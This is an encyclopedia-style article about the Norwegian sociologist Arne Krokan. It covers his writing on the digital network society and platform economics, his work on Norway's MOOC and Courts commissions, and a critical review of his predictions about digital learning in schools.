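# Arne Krokan: Norwegian sociologist of the digital economy

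## Who is Arne Krokan, and what did he do at NTNU?

Arne Krokan is a Norwegian sociologist and professor emeritus at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), whose main campus is in Trondheim. He writes about how digital technology affects businesses, public services, schools and daily life. He often argues that Norway is moving from industrial society to what he calls the digital network society (*digitalt nettsamfunn*), and that organisations formed in industrial society will have to change how they work.

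Norwegians outside the university are most likely to know him as an author or lecturer. In the author note to a chapter on schools, Krokan (2017) wrote that he had given several hundred lectures. He has written textbooks on the digital economy, and the government has appointed him to two commissions, first one on online courses in higher education and later one on the organisation of the courts.

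He has also worked for years with Asbjørn Rolstadås, an emeritus professor of engineering at NTNU and a former president of the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences (NTVA), which publishes books on technology for general readers. Both men are credited on *Teknologien endrer samfunnet* ("Technology Changes Society", 2017) and, with colleagues, on *Det Nye Digitale Norge* ("The New Digital Norway", 2019), *Den digitale hverdagen* ("Digital Everyday Life", 2021) and *Natur og teknologi* ("Nature and Technology", 2025). *Natur og teknologi* marked the academy's seventieth anniversary.

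### Posts and titles

According to the author note in the 2025 book, Krokan was a professor for more than twenty years, at the Department of Sociology and Political Science and at a department of economics and technology management, before he became emeritus. That one sentence is the fullest account of his university career. The 2017 note adds that he has a dr.polit., a Norwegian doctorate in social science. Authors usually supply such notes themselves, so this is best read as his own account, although government documents independently confirm that he was a professor at NTNU. Neither the notes nor the government documents give his earlier studies, the year and subject of his doctorate, his first posts, the dates of his promotion and retirement, or the courses he taught.

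If Krokan had spent more than twenty years as a professor by June 2025, the date of the book's foreword, he became one no later than 2005. He still appeared as a serving professor in 2021, so he probably became emeritus between then and mid-2025.

His title is more confusing because it varies between sources. In June 2013 the government appointed a commission on MOOCs, massive open online courses that anyone may join. The English version of its 2014 report, on the government's website Regjeringen.no, lists him as "Professor of Sociology". By 2017 he was professor of "technology, communication, organisation and management". This may not have been a new chair, because *Den digitale dommer* ("The Digital Judge"), an article he wrote with the Bergen law professor Ragna Aarli, again presented him as a professor of sociology (Krokan and Aarli, 2020). The NTVA book used the longer title again in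 2021.

So Krokan did not simply switch from one title to the other. The most likely explanation is that sociology was his discipline, the long title described the field he worked in, and he or his editors picked whichever suited the readers. The MOOC commission's list gives a discipline for each of its professors (its chair, Berit Kjeldstad, was a professor of physics), and the law journal likewise gave Aarli's subject as law. The evidence about Krokan's departments is firmer, because he names two himself. One belonged to the social sciences and the other was closer to engineering and business, which fits his remark in 2017 that he worked where those two communities meet. His wording does not make clear whether he moved from one to the other or held posts in both at once.

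NTNU has given Krokan the status of *merittert underviser*, which the university translates as "excellent teaching practitioner". Teachers apply for it and must meet formal requirements, and heads of department help to find candidates. According to NTNU's *Pedagogical merit*, the scheme is meant to draw attention to the work of developing good teaching. The award suggests that colleagues took his teaching seriously, but it doesn't measure what his students learned.

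His public appointments are easier to date. The MOOC commission met from August 2013 to April 2014. The government appointed the Courts Commission on 11 August 2017. Krokan was one of the members who signed its final report, Domstolkommisjonen's *Den tredje statsmakt* (2020) ("The Third Branch of Government"), on 30 September 2020. By 2025 he was also on the board of NTVA.

### The blockchain programme

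In his lecture slides *Deling plattform tillit* ("Sharing Platform Trust"), Krokan listed six doctoral fellows under the heading "NTNU Blockchain". A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that people can rely on it without a bank or public registry in the middle. Three of the fellows had projects on the technology itself. One worked on health, one on industrial value chains (the steps from raw material to finished product), and one on organisation, the public sector and business models.

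The slides are undated, but they probably come from around 2017 or 2018, because they share their title with a book he published in 2018 and one of their headings repeats the title of the 2017 anthology. The slide has no names on it, and its list does not show whether Krokan led the programme, supervised the fellow who studied organisation, or simply told an audience about something his university was doing.

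The slides do show how he wanted people to think about such a programme. A diagram with the words technology, organisation and society appears several times, captioned "the complicated interplay", and three of the six projects fall outside its purely technical part. Judging by his other writing, blockchain was never central to his thinking. In the article on judges, Krokan and Aarli mentioned it as an alternative to digital platforms that has caught on especially in corrupt countries, where people lack a third party they can trust, but then wrote about platforms and artificial intelligence instead.

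### The digital network society

Krokan's underlying thesis is that people organise work around the limits of the technology they have. When they could coordinate only through meetings, telephones and paper, it made sense to build hierarchies with fixed offices and working hours. Digital services remove many of those limits, so the old form of organisation no longer makes sense, and anyone who buys the new tools but keeps the old routines misses most of the benefit. Krokan uses the term "digital network society" for what emerges when enough organisations have made the change.

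Krokan, Øien and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument, a historical one, in the opening chapter of the 2021 book. They begin with the railway. Trains ran in both directions on a single track, so somebody had to decide where they would meet, which was hard when almost every Norwegian district kept its own time. Clocks in the neighbouring towns of Oslo and Drammen differed by four minutes. Norway introduced a common time in 1895. In the United States, railway companies divided their lines into geographical zones and made someone responsible for coordination in each. According to the chapter, this led to the hierarchy, which the sociologist Max Weber later described as bureaucracy.

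This account simplifies the history. Armies had chains of command long before railways, and in the 2017 chapter Krokan traced the discipline of the nineteenth-century school back to military organisation. The railway example supports a weaker claim, that a new technology can create a coordination problem which makes one form of organisation spread. That claim is enough for most of his argument. But the hierarchy need not disappear when the problem eases, since people may keep it for other reasons, such as knowing whom to hold responsible.

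In the network society, platforms take over much of the work that hierarchies did. Krokan defines a platform as a digital arena where parties who start out as strangers can make various transactions. He and his co-authors write that firms on platforms may be competitors one moment and partners the next. The publisher's summary of Krokan (2018), *Deling, plattform, tillit*, uses "platform society" and "digital network society" interchangeably. According to the summary, industrial society became very good at producing goods but never learned to exchange them or use them efficiently.

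Krokan, Øien and colleagues cite well-known business failures as evidence that the change is under way. Kodak invented the digital camera and still went bankrupt, while Instagram, with thirteen employees, took over photo sharing. Nokia's share of the mobile phone market fell from 51% to under 3% in five years after Apple built a phone around an app store, where outside developers could sell their own programs. These cases show that large firms can fall when they underestimate a new way of doing business, but the authors chose them because the firms fell. The chapter does not count established companies that adapted slowly and survived, which would be evidence against its thesis.

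The chapter also describes drawbacks to the change. Companies such as Uber and Upwork insist that they merely connect people and are not employers in the ordinary sense. As a result, according to the chapter, people are again working if and when somebody calls for them, as was common before industrialisation. Norwegian trade unions grew strong because factories gathered workers in one place, and platforms scatter them again. In his own chapter of the 2025 book, Krokan went further and compared the large technology companies to the institutions that gained power in the Enlightenment, when the clergy lost influence. He writes that the companies are now taking over dominant positions while universities are under pressure.

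### Schools and courts

Unlike Kodak, public institutions such as primary schools and district courts have no competitors that could bankrupt them. They change only if someone decides to change them, and in much of his writing Krokan tries to persuade the people who make that decision.

Krokan's favourite example is the school class, which groups children by age, whatever they already know. In a 2017 chapter, he traced it to the blackboard, an early nineteenth-century invention that let one teacher show something to a whole group. The number of pupils who could read the writing on the board limited the size of the class. He concluded that schools are organised the way they are because of the technology of the time. But the chapter also includes other causes. Industry needed obedient workers, and the state wanted control over what children learned, so it required approved teachers and national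 examinations. Those motives could persist without the blackboard, which may be one reason why schools have changed less than he thinks they could.

Krokan applied the idea in detail to the courts. He backed the Courts Commission's report, but the members disagreed about how closely it should describe the technical possibilities, and he added a 35-page annex under his own name, *Digital transformasjon av domstolene* ("Digital Transformation of the Courts"). In it, he examined a project to make the larger courts paperless by 2023. He wrote that the project would mainly replace paper documents with PDF files and leave the basic work processes unchanged.

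One of his practical examples was Lovisa, a case-management system that Norwegian courts had used since 2003. It had once won an international prize, but much of its content was in plain text files, so a judge who wanted to find every case about a certain type of offence in practice had to know each case number. Another example was a dispute over the expulsion of a foreign citizen, where six separate systems could hold the same identity details because each agency had built its own. To solve these problems, the agencies would have to agree on how to structure and share their data, not just scan more paper. That is a question of organisation, in line with his thesis.

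He and Aarli also considered the judge's own work, in an article that distinguishes four uses of technology: it can support existing processes, help create new ones, take over some of the judge's tasks, or check the quality of the judge's decisions. To show that there was room for improvement, they cited an analysis by the economists Manudeep Bhuller and Henrik Sigstad for the commission. It covered about 40,000 criminal cases from 2005 to 2017, which the courts had assigned at random to 531 judges. The typical judge gave an unconditional prison sentence in 54% of cases, but the share ranged from 15% to 75% across judges.

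When cases are distributed randomly, differences that large are hard to explain by the cases alone, and they are a serious problem for anyone who expects equal treatment. They do not show that old technology is to blame, or that new technology would help. Krokan and Aarli cautioned that applying the law usually calls for judgement, and that courts must give reasons others can check. They also cited a scandal at NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, where staff throughout the system had followed a wrong reading of the law, and noted that automation could make such errors even harder to discover.

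In his annex, Krokan said the most urgent measure was a far simpler one, for the state to buy recording equipment for the courts. The law had required courts to record testimony in civil cases since 2008 and in criminal cases since 2018, except where they had no equipment. Because there was too little money to equip the country's 400 courtrooms, the exception usually applied.

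## What did he teach about the digital economy?

Krokan explained the economics behind the digital network society in two textbooks published by Cappelen Damm. The older one, *Den digitale økonomien* ("The Digital Economy"), is a broad introduction to digital goods, online trade and business models. The newer one, *Deling, plattform, tillit* ("Sharing, Platform, Trust"), is a 320-page book about platforms.

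The older book's contents list is undated, but its headings suggest around 2010. None mentions platforms or the sharing economy, and one, "Better than free", is also the title of a 2008 essay by the American technology writer Kevin Kelly. *Smart læring* ("Smart Learning"), the book on digital media in education that Haakonsen reviewed, came out in 2012. The author note to Krokan's chapter *Plattformer og sosiale medier* ("Platforms and Social Media") (2017) describes his latest book, from 2017, as being about sharing-economy platforms and multi-sided markets. This is presumably *Deling, plattform, tillit*, which libraries date to 2018. The chapter makes much the same argument in a few pages. *Homo appiens*, on how technology changes people's lives, came later.

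### Goods that cost almost nothing to copy

The argument starts from a difference between digital and physical goods. *Den digitale økonomien* has a section called "Out stealing horses, or texts", which plays on the title of a Norwegian novel. Stealing a horse deprives the owner of it, but copying a text leaves the original in place. The first copy of a film or a computer program may cost millions to make, but further copies cost almost nothing.

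This is a problem for sellers, because competition tends to push prices down towards the cost of producing one more unit. The textbook has a chapter on digital services as commodities, meaning goods that buyers regard as interchangeable, and its headings include several ways to avoid this pressure on prices, such as brands, bundles and experiences. Another section covers "freemium", where a company gives away a basic version and charges for a better one.

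Economists had already worked out most of this. *Digital Economics*, a survey of the field by Goldfarb and Tucker (2017), lists copying as one of five costs that digital technology reduces, along with searching, transporting, tracking and verifying.

### Six costs of making a deal

Besides the price, a buyer spends time and money finding a product, comparing it with others, negotiating and making sure the seller delivers. The World Bank's *The economics of the internet* (2016) calls these transaction costs "old economics" and says the internet has dramatically reduced them.

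Krokan's textbook divides transaction costs into six types: search, information, bargaining, decision, evaluation and enforcement. The list is close to one that the economist Carl Dahlman published in 1979, which had three pairs: search and information, bargaining and decision, and policing and enforcement. Krokan lists each type separately and has evaluation where Dahlman had policing.

A made-up example shows how the six add up. Suppose a woman in Trondheim needs a van for a Saturday and would pay up to 1,200 kroner for it. A stranger across town has one he isn't using and wants at least 600. A deal would leave them 600 kroner better off in total, minus the cost of arranging it. An hour of either person's time counts as 200 kroner.

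| Cost | Without a platform | Kroner | With a platform | Kroner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Two hours of advertising and phone calls | 400 | 15 minutes with a map and filters | 50 |
| Information | An hour of questions about the van and its insurance | 200 | 15 minutes reading the profile and reviews | 50 |
| Bargaining | Half an hour on price and terms | 100 | Fixed price, standard terms | 0 |
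| Decision | Half an hour weighing up other offers | 100 | 15 minutes comparing listings | 50 |
| Evaluation | Half an hour inspecting the van before and after | 100 | 15 minutes taking photographs | 50 |
| Enforcement | 2% risk of a dispute that costs 10,000 | 200 | 0.5% risk, thanks to insurance and ratings | 50 |
| Platform fee | None | 0 | Flat fee | 150 |
| **Total** | | **1,100** | | **400** |

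Without a platform, the two would spend 1,100 kroner to gain 600, so the van stays unused. With one, they have 200 kroner left to share. Krokan sees so much promise in spare rooms, boats and cars because platforms make such deals worthwhile. He mentions Nabobil, a Norwegian service for renting other people's cars, and argues that cheap access removes many of the advantages of owning. The Daily Economy's *What Uber and AirBnB Really Sell* makes the same case, with three transaction costs instead of six.

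In the same example, the platform could raise its fee from 150 kroner to almost 350 before the two people gave up on the deal, if no rival offered the service for less.

### Trust between strangers

The hardest cost to remove is the risk that the other person cheats. When strangers trade, the seller wants the money first and the buyer wants the goods first. According to Krokan, people in industrial society solved this by dealing with each other long enough to build trust. Those who could not do so wrote contracts, but a contract helps only if somebody can enforce it. Getting money back from a dishonest seller in a small town in China may cost more than the buyer lost.

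Banks offered another solution long before the internet. Savers trust the bank, so they don't have to judge whether each borrower is honest. Krokan argues that platforms do something similar when they show how people behaved in earlier deals. He calls such a go-between "a confidence man", though in English the term normally means a swindler.

He backs this up with research on eBay by Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan, reporting that sellers with a good reputation got prices 8% higher than newcomers did. The figure comes from an experiment in which an established dealer sold matching lots of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. This design isolates the effect of reputation well, so the result is decent evidence that buyers pay more when they trust the seller. But the experiment covered only one dealer and one kind of product, so it is weak evidence that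 buyers generally pay 8% more.

Krokan also writes that ratings carry trust from one situation to another. This is true within a platform, but a seller with ten years of good reviews on eBay usually has to start again on a competing site. The ratings that protect buyers therefore also make it harder for sellers to leave.

### Network effects and Metcalfe's law

Ratings are more useful when many people leave them, which Krokan treats as one case of a network effect. He explains network effects by comparing a platform with an old town square. In the square, other buyers usually made a buyer worse off by driving up the price. On a platform, more buyers attract more sellers, who make the service better for buyers. Economists call this a two-sided market, or a multi-sided one if there are more than two groups. The Digital Regulation Platform's *Explanation of externalities on digital platforms*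 (2020) likewise describes two groups of users who affect each other without having a direct relationship.

Krokan uses Uber as an example. He writes that ordinary taxis have fixed prices and variable waiting times, while Uber has a fixed waiting time and variable prices. Uber's fares rise with demand, and the higher fares bring more drivers onto the road.

*Den digitale økonomien* has a section on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of Ethernet. Under this rule, a network's value grows in proportion to the number of possible links between its users. Each of n users can link to n − 1 others, and each link joins two people, so the number of links is n(n − 1)/2. Ten users have 45 possible links and a hundred users have 4,950, so the larger network should be worth 110 times as much.

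The obvious objection to Metcalfe's law is that most of those links are worth very little, since nobody wants to talk to everyone on the telephone network. In a 2006 article, Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly proposed that value grows in proportion to n log n. They reasoned, roughly, that a person's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. By that formula, going from ten users to a hundred makes the network 20 times as valuable, compared with 110 times under Metcalfe's law. They also pointed out that network companies had often refused to connect with each other, which would be very odd if joining two networks created as much value as Metcalfe's law implies.

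Metcalfe, however, showed in 2013 that his law fitted Facebook's revenue over the previous decade, and a group of Chinese researchers found in 2015 that it fitted both Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent better than the alternatives did. It is hard to conclude much from those fits, because revenue is a poor measure of value to users and Facebook got better at selling advertisements as it grew. But under either formula, each user gets more value from a larger network, so the general point that size attracts more users doesn't depend on Metcalfe's law.

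### Platforms as a third way to organise work

Krokan combines these ideas in the 2018 book. According to its summary, multi-sided markets lower the cost of trade more than value chains and hierarchical organisations can.

In the 2017 chapter, Krokan reasons that a job too big for one person has usually gone to either a market or an organisation. Markets are flexible, but buyers and sellers must negotiate every time. Organisations avoid much of that cost but are limited to the skills they already have. Krokan argues that platforms combine the flexibility of a market with costs even lower than a firm's. He cites the Nobel-winning economist Ronald Coase, who explained firms as a way to save on transaction costs, and asks whether firms as we know them will survive if platforms save more.

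Coase's own theory leads to a less clear answer. In his 1937 article on why firms exist, he noted that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. Firms may therefore grow or shrink, depending on which cost falls more. Lower coordination costs can evidently support a large hierarchy as well as replace one. Amazon, for example, runs one of the largest marketplaces in the world and also employs more than a million people, many of them in warehouses with a very traditional chain of command.

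Krokan's textbooks mostly use other people's ideas, as textbooks usually do. Besides Coase's transaction costs, they draw on the theory of two-sided markets, which owes much to Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, and on increasing returns, which W. Brian Arthur did much to develop and which has its own section in the older book. Krokan was also not the first to combine these ideas. Henten and Windekilde (2015) had already applied transaction costs and multi-sided platforms to Airbnb and Uber. A Norwegian commission on the sharing economy also used transaction costs as its theoretical starting point in NOU 2017: 4, which the Norwegian government published a year before Krokan's book.

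His own contribution seems to be the selection of material, the Norwegian examples and the way he fits the economics into a story about the end of industrial society. He also sorts platforms into three generations. The first, such as Windows, let outsiders write programs for it. The second, Apple's App Store, added a way for them to get paid. In the third, which includes Facebook, users supply much of what other users come for. These categories are useful for explaining the history to students, but they don't add to the theory.

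### Power and work on platforms

Krokan recognized that the companies that run platforms set the rules. He wrote that Apple decides who may sell in its store and on what terms, so market forces alone do not determine who succeeds. He also complained that Facebook removed pictures of breastfeeding mothers that Norwegian newspapers would have printed. He thought this happened because a global service has little room for cultural differences.

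But his main argument is about efficiency, and it barely covers who gets the savings. In *The Economics of Platforms*, Belleflamme and Peitz define a platform partly by the role of the firm that runs it, which partly determines how large the benefits are and who receives them. Others in Norway and abroad were also paying more attention to this question. *The Platform Society*, an academic book published in 2018, the same year as Krokan's, focused on public values. In the foreword to the 2021 anthology by Rolstadås and colleagues, the academy's president, Torbjørn Digernes, warned that large companies were concentrating power as they learned more about people and society.

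A platform with power over its users can still fail in some of the markets it enters. In 2017 Krokan described Facebook's Instant Articles, which showed newspaper stories inside the app, as a major threat to the traditional media. Facebook's owner, Meta, closed the feature in 2023.

Krokan wrote that platforms benefit people who can earn money from things they don't fully use, but hurt those whose traditional jobs disappear. Tenants also suffer when landlords switch to short lets on Airbnb. He found it natural that trade unions opposed platforms, which weaken their power base. He remarked that the term was unflattering when a representative of LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, called Uber drivers *løsarbeidere* (casual labourers) on television.

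LO has since used the word in the title of a memo, *Løsarbeid i plattformøkonomien* (2026) ("Casual Labour in the Platform Economy"). The memo covers some of the same mechanisms as Krokan's chapter, but from the worker's side. Krokan presented ratings as a safeguard for customers and wrote that Uber and Lyft suspend drivers who fall below 4.7 out of five. According to LO, workers can lose jobs or be shut out altogether because of a poor rating, without explanation or right of appeal. Variable pricing, which Krokan praised for getting more cars onto the road, makes workers' income unpredictable. They often pay for their own equipment and earn nothing while they wait.

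LO has an obvious interest here, but its account of control by algorithm draws on Sigurd Oppegaard, a researcher at the labour research institute Fafo. If the account is right, it seriously weakens the claim that platforms replace hierarchies, because the company still assigns the work, sets the pay and punishes poor performance. It does this through an app, without an employer's obligations.

Platforms have also spread more slowly in Norwegian working life than talk of the end of industrial organisations would suggest. Fafo's *Sharing economy in a labour perspective* (2018) found that platform work was still marginal in the year Krokan's book came out. LO, citing a later Fafo report, says Norway had 51 platform companies in 2017 and 71 in 2024. That is clear growth, but it doesn't show how many people work through these companies.

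The unions have not simply lost their power base either. Foodora couriers went on strike in 2019 and won a collective agreement. Jesnes (2025), in *Power relations in app-based food delivery in Norway*, used the company to study what happens when an app-based business enters a well-organised labour market. Since 2024, Norwegian law has presumed that a worker is an employee unless the company can show otherwise. Oppegaard (2026), in *How Gig Capitalism Came to Thrive in Nordic Labor Markets*, concludes that platform companies have grown by finding gaps in the protection that Nordic labour institutions offer, without overthrowing those institutions.

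## What did he advise on digital learning, and how has it held up?

On 21 June 2013 the Norwegian government appointed Krokan and ten others to a commission on MOOCs, chaired by Berit Kjeldstad, then NTNU's pro-rector for education. According to the education blogger acreelman (2014), in *Norwegian MOOC commission*, Norway was the first country to set up such a commission. The MOOC Commission published its final report, *MOOCs for Norway* (2014), or NOU 2014: 5, on 16 June 2014. The report was joint work, so it shows what Krokan was prepared to support but not which ideas were his.

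### The commission's proposals

The government asked the MOOC Commission to map the growth of MOOCs, consider what they meant for higher education and lifelong learning, and put a price on its proposals. The members concluded that Norwegian higher education was digitising too slowly and that the universities would not speed up enough on their own. The MOOC Commission therefore recommended a five-year national programme with these annual costs:

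| Proposal | Million kroner a year |
|---|---|
| MOOC platforms in Norwegian and Sámi, and a central support service | 40 |
| Research on technology in higher education | 15 |
| A research community for learning analytics (the use of data on what students do to improve teaching) | 15 |
| MOOCs for people in work | 50–300 |
| MOOCs that let school pupils start on more advanced courses early | 10 |
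| **Total** | **130–380** |

The lower and higher totals differ only in the amount for courses for people in work. The MOOC Commission called 50 million kroner a minimum and wanted far more, but acknowledged that it had not examined the costs in detail. Cheaper proposals included a national portal for Norwegian MOOCs and trials of new kinds of exam. The members also thought MOOCs should in principle be free.

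The members' interim report, *Tid for MOOC* (2013) ("Time for MOOCs"), had argued that MOOCs could both improve higher education and open it to more people. But the evidence it cited on access was discouraging. In a survey of nearly 35,000 participants in the University of Pennsylvania's MOOCs, most were already well educated. In Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, nearly 80% of participants belonged to the richest 6% of the population. These results fit better with the most expensive proposal, further training for people who already have jobs, than with the hope of reaching people universities had shut out.

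The replies were mostly friendly. NTNU's *Svar på høring av NOU 2014:5 MOOC til Norge* (2014) supported most of the recommendations, unsurprisingly, since three of the eleven members came from NTNU. The university offered to host the support service and the learning analytics community. But it criticised xMOOCs, the large video courses that most of the recommendations took as their starting point, as the product of an outdated view of learning. It preferred courses where participants work together and help develop the material, and wrote that quality should come before size if the two conflicted.

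The employers' federation NHO backed the five-year programme and agreed that the universities had been too slow. But in its *Høringssvar* (2014), NHO complained that the commission had not broken the budget down into activities and had left out vocational education. It also warned that without proper incentives, the work would depend too much on enthusiasts.

The head of Campus NooA, a Norwegian provider of online courses, was more sceptical. He pointed to Sweden, where the state had spent several hundred million kronor on online courses over three years and universities had dropped many good ones when the money ran out. He also asked why the state should favour MOOCs when many needs were small. His company, for example, had made a Spanish course for about 50 adopting parents. He had an interest as a competitor, but the Swedish example was a serious objection to a programme that would also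 last only a few years.

### What the government did

The education minister, Torbjørn Røe Isaksen (2013), had told an audience in Washington that MOOCs gave Norway great opportunities for change, but funding was slower to follow. The ministry gave 10 million kroner in 2014 for MOOCs for mathematics teachers, but this grant was already in place when the commission reported. The education directorate, Udir, has published a report on the spring 2015 pilot.

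Koch (2017) and Andreas Holm Bakke reviewed the recommendations in their introduction to *MOOC i høyere utdanning* ("MOOCs in Higher Education"). They considered SLATE, a learning analytics centre partly funded by the ministry, the most concrete result, though it went to the University of Bergen, not NTNU. They wrote that several other proposals had been carried out despite a lack of follow-up and funding from the ministry. BIBSYS, a state agency that ran digital services for universities, offered two MOOC platforms in Norwegian, though not in Sámi, and the portal mooc.no. Even the portal is hard to credit to the commission, because BIBSYS had started a pilot version before the final report.

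Koch and Bakke worked for Norgesuniversitetet, an agency for digital higher education whose director had sat on the commission, so they had reason to present the commission's work as a success. This makes their remarks about the ministry more credible. The supply of courses did grow. In *MOOCs for Norway*, Kjeldstad (2015) counted one course on mooc.no in autumn 2013 and 16 in spring 2015. But in its annual report for 2015, Norgesuniversitetet still described digital learning in higher education as less widespread than expected.

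### Norway's first MOOC

The only course on Kjeldstad's list for autumn 2013 was Krokan's *Teknologiendring og samfunnsutvikling* ("Technological Change and Social Development"). The commission's interim report describes it as Norway's first MOOC and the largest further-education course NTNU had ever had, with about 900 students. That passage doesn't name the teacher, but Krokan writes in his chapter of the 2017 collection that he started the course, and Koch and Bakke also credit him with Norway's first MOOC. He was therefore running a MOOC while helping to advise the government on MOOCs.

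He had needed a simple platform within three months, and NTNU's IT staff could not provide it, so BIBSYS installed one called Canvas. Krokan filled it with the text of two of his own books, with the publisher's permission, and added short videos, small assignments and an open Facebook group. He used the same material for a free version without an exam and several versions with one. He later made a second MOOC, *Smart læring*, based on his book of the same name. The course attracted several thousand participants.

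Most of his chapter is about how badly such courses fitted the university's routines. Nobody knew which office could issue a course certificate with NTNU's logo. The university measured teaching in lecture hours, so it was unclear how to count a four-minute video that took a day to make. Krokan also wanted each student to mark three to five other students' papers, mainly because they would learn from reading them. NTNU's lawyers concluded that the law did not allow this for final grades.

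The law was not the only obstacle. In its 2014 reply, NTNU had explained that a department could ask the ministry for an exemption, and that it would find such a trial interesting. According to Krokan, nobody applied. He had also started the first course without seeking permission or formal support. A nursing-history MOOC in the same collection had about 25 contributors inside the University of Tromsø and early backing from the university's leadership. Some of Krokan's difficulties may have come from working alone, although he might never have started if he had waited for that much support.

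Money was another problem. A full campus course with 30 students brought in about 600,000 kroner, while online students paid 5,000 kroner each, so the online version needed 120 paying students to earn as much. In spring 2017 *Smart læring* had 150 and the older course had 80. When Krokan made one course free in spring 2016, about 200 people signed up and more than 100 passed. That autumn about 500 joined, but fewer than 150 took the exam. By 2017 NTNU's MOOCs were inactive, and courses with exams, some of them free, had replaced them.

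Krokan advised every university to have a strategy for digital learning and to train its staff to carry it out. To speed things up, he suggested requiring each department to find online courses elsewhere that its students could take for credit. He thought teachers should give live lectures only where these had a clear advantage. He also wanted trials of adaptive learning, partly to find out whether it led to better and faster learning.

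### Software that adapts to the pupil

In his 2017 chapter on the blackboard and the school class, Krokan argued that schools no longer had to teach by age group and that digital learning could be faster, more enjoyable and more effective than the traditional classroom. He did not consider the traditional classroom a great success. In the 2015 mathematics exam for tenth-graders, 42% received one of the two lowest grades.

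Adaptive software, as he describes it, first tests what the student knows and then assigns material at that level. A university algebra student may have to go back to fractions from primary school. The software then tests the student again. Students who fail get different material, such as a film, a game or a written explanation, until they have mastered the topic. The program chooses material based on what helped earlier students in the same position, much as Netflix recommends films.

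Suppose 200 earlier students failed the same test on fractions. Half of them then watched a video, and 60 of those passed the next test. The other half played a game, and 75 passed. The program would give the next student the game. Krokan concluded that such systems renew themselves and do not need experts to check new material, because whatever works badly disappears. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups were equally good to begin with. The game may also have prepared students for the next test without helping them remember fractions a month later, and only someone who knows the subject would notice that.

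Krokan reported that American universities with adaptive mathematics courses had seen fewer dropouts, fewer failures and better grades. He gave no source, and any improvement could also have come from other changes to the courses.

He was more careful about privacy. The software records when students work, what they know and where they struggle, and may be able to predict whether they will reach their goals. It can also reveal which pupils are socially isolated. Krokan asked who should have access to this information, how much parents should know, and whether pupils should see how they compare with their classmates. He also asked whether the same information motivates students who start out weak and those who start out strong, and admitted that little was known about such matters. His questions have held up well. Six years later, a government-appointed expert group took up many of them in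 NOU 2023: 19, on the use of data about pupils and students.

### Did iPads put Bærum's pupils two years ahead?

Krokan's boldest claim in the chapter is that first-graders with iPads in Bærum, a wealthy municipality outside Oslo, read as well as third-graders taught in the old way. Again, he gave no source.

The effect would be enormous. Researchers often express test results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. In American figures that Carolyn Hill, Howard Bloom and colleagues published in 2008, pupils' reading improved by about 1.6 standard deviations between the end of first grade and the end of third. An average first-grader who improved that much would be ahead of about 94% of the year group. Very few teaching methods have had an effect close to that size.

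There was also little experience to go on. According to Kaaløy's *Digital skolehverdag i Bærum kommune*, Bærum tried iPads in a few classes in 2013, then extended them to three primary schools in January 2015 and to seven in August 2016. *Evaluering av digital skolehverdag* (Berrum, Fyhn and colleagues, 2017), an evaluation for the municipality, reported that a new survey confirmed earlier positive findings, but the survey covered what people thought about iPads and couldn't show how well six-year-olds read.

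Other researchers looked at test results. Their first study used national data from 2014 to 2016, according to the research site Utdanningsforskning. In a follow-up, they found that the effect of tablets on achievement varied and that boys seemed to benefit more than girls, although they could not rule out other explanations. These findings do not show a two-year lead.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Annika Agélii Genlott and Åke Grönlund found in 2013 that Swedish first-graders who learned to read by writing on computers did better than pupils in ordinary classes. Bærum's first-graders also wrote stories on their iPads, so the writing may have helped them more than the device did. Bærum still does well, with the best results on national tests and exams among the large municipalities compared in the municipality's own *KOSTRA analyse 2025* (2025). But its parents are unusually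 well educated, and by then tablets were common elsewhere too.

### AI as a teacher

Krokan's prediction about AI was much better. He expected schools to have teaching material made by AI "relatively soon", and perhaps even AI "teachers". He based this on two modest examples. An American university had hidden a robot among its online teaching assistants, and students struggled to tell which one it was. Norwegian newspapers had also just printed their first football report written by an algorithm. He wondered, too, whether AI might one day write texts to suit each reader's level, which chatbots now do routinely.

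Three randomised trials from 2026 produced very different results on how well AI tutors teach. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it. The company was testing its own product, and teachers led the sessions.

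*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, an online learning service that Krokan had praised, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who had Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, but they seldom used the tutor, and pupils who had Khan Academy without it made similar gains. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

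The best result therefore came from a classroom with a teacher in charge, which does little to support the idea that software can replace the class. The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone also gained the most. Krokan had foreseen something similar when he wrote that if everyone learned at their own pace, some would get very far in a short time, while others might never reach the goals for their age.

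### Has school practice changed?

Krokan complained that schools shut technology out, for example by collecting phones in "mobile hotels" before lessons. He compared this to protecting the past from the future. He predicted that most of it would change within 5 to 10 years, by 2027 at the latest, as children who had grown up with iPads filled the schools. Others estimated 10 to 20 years, a period that ends in 2037.

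He was right about the equipment. A University of Oslo table from the early 2020s shows that many municipalities had a device for every pupil. Bodø had 6,064 for 6,064 pupils, although Moss had only 1,023 for 5,293. But pupils still move through ten years of compulsory school with others their own age. That did not change after the pandemic forced every school in the country to teach online for weeks in the spring of 2020.

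Policy on phones and screens has moved in the opposite direction from what he expected. In 2024 the education directorate recommended that schools keep phones out of lessons. Bærum still lends its pupils tablets, but Bærum kommune (2024) told families that children in grades 1 to 10 could install only apps from the municipality's catalogue.

Krokan thought change would be slow mainly because many people don't like it, but there were better reasons for caution. According to a 2024 research note for the Stortinget, Norway's parliament, pupils understand longer texts less well on a screen than on paper. The note recommended using both and choosing according to the task. The same year, the economist Sara Abrahamsson found that phone bans in Norwegian lower secondary schools reduced bullying and improved girls' grades. The research on tablets is less negative. Udir noted that reports of negative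 effects became rarer between 2016 and 2018 and that tablets can motivate pupils, but that not all teachers get the chance to keep their digital skills up to date.

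## How did he become a public commentator, and what did he tell his audience?

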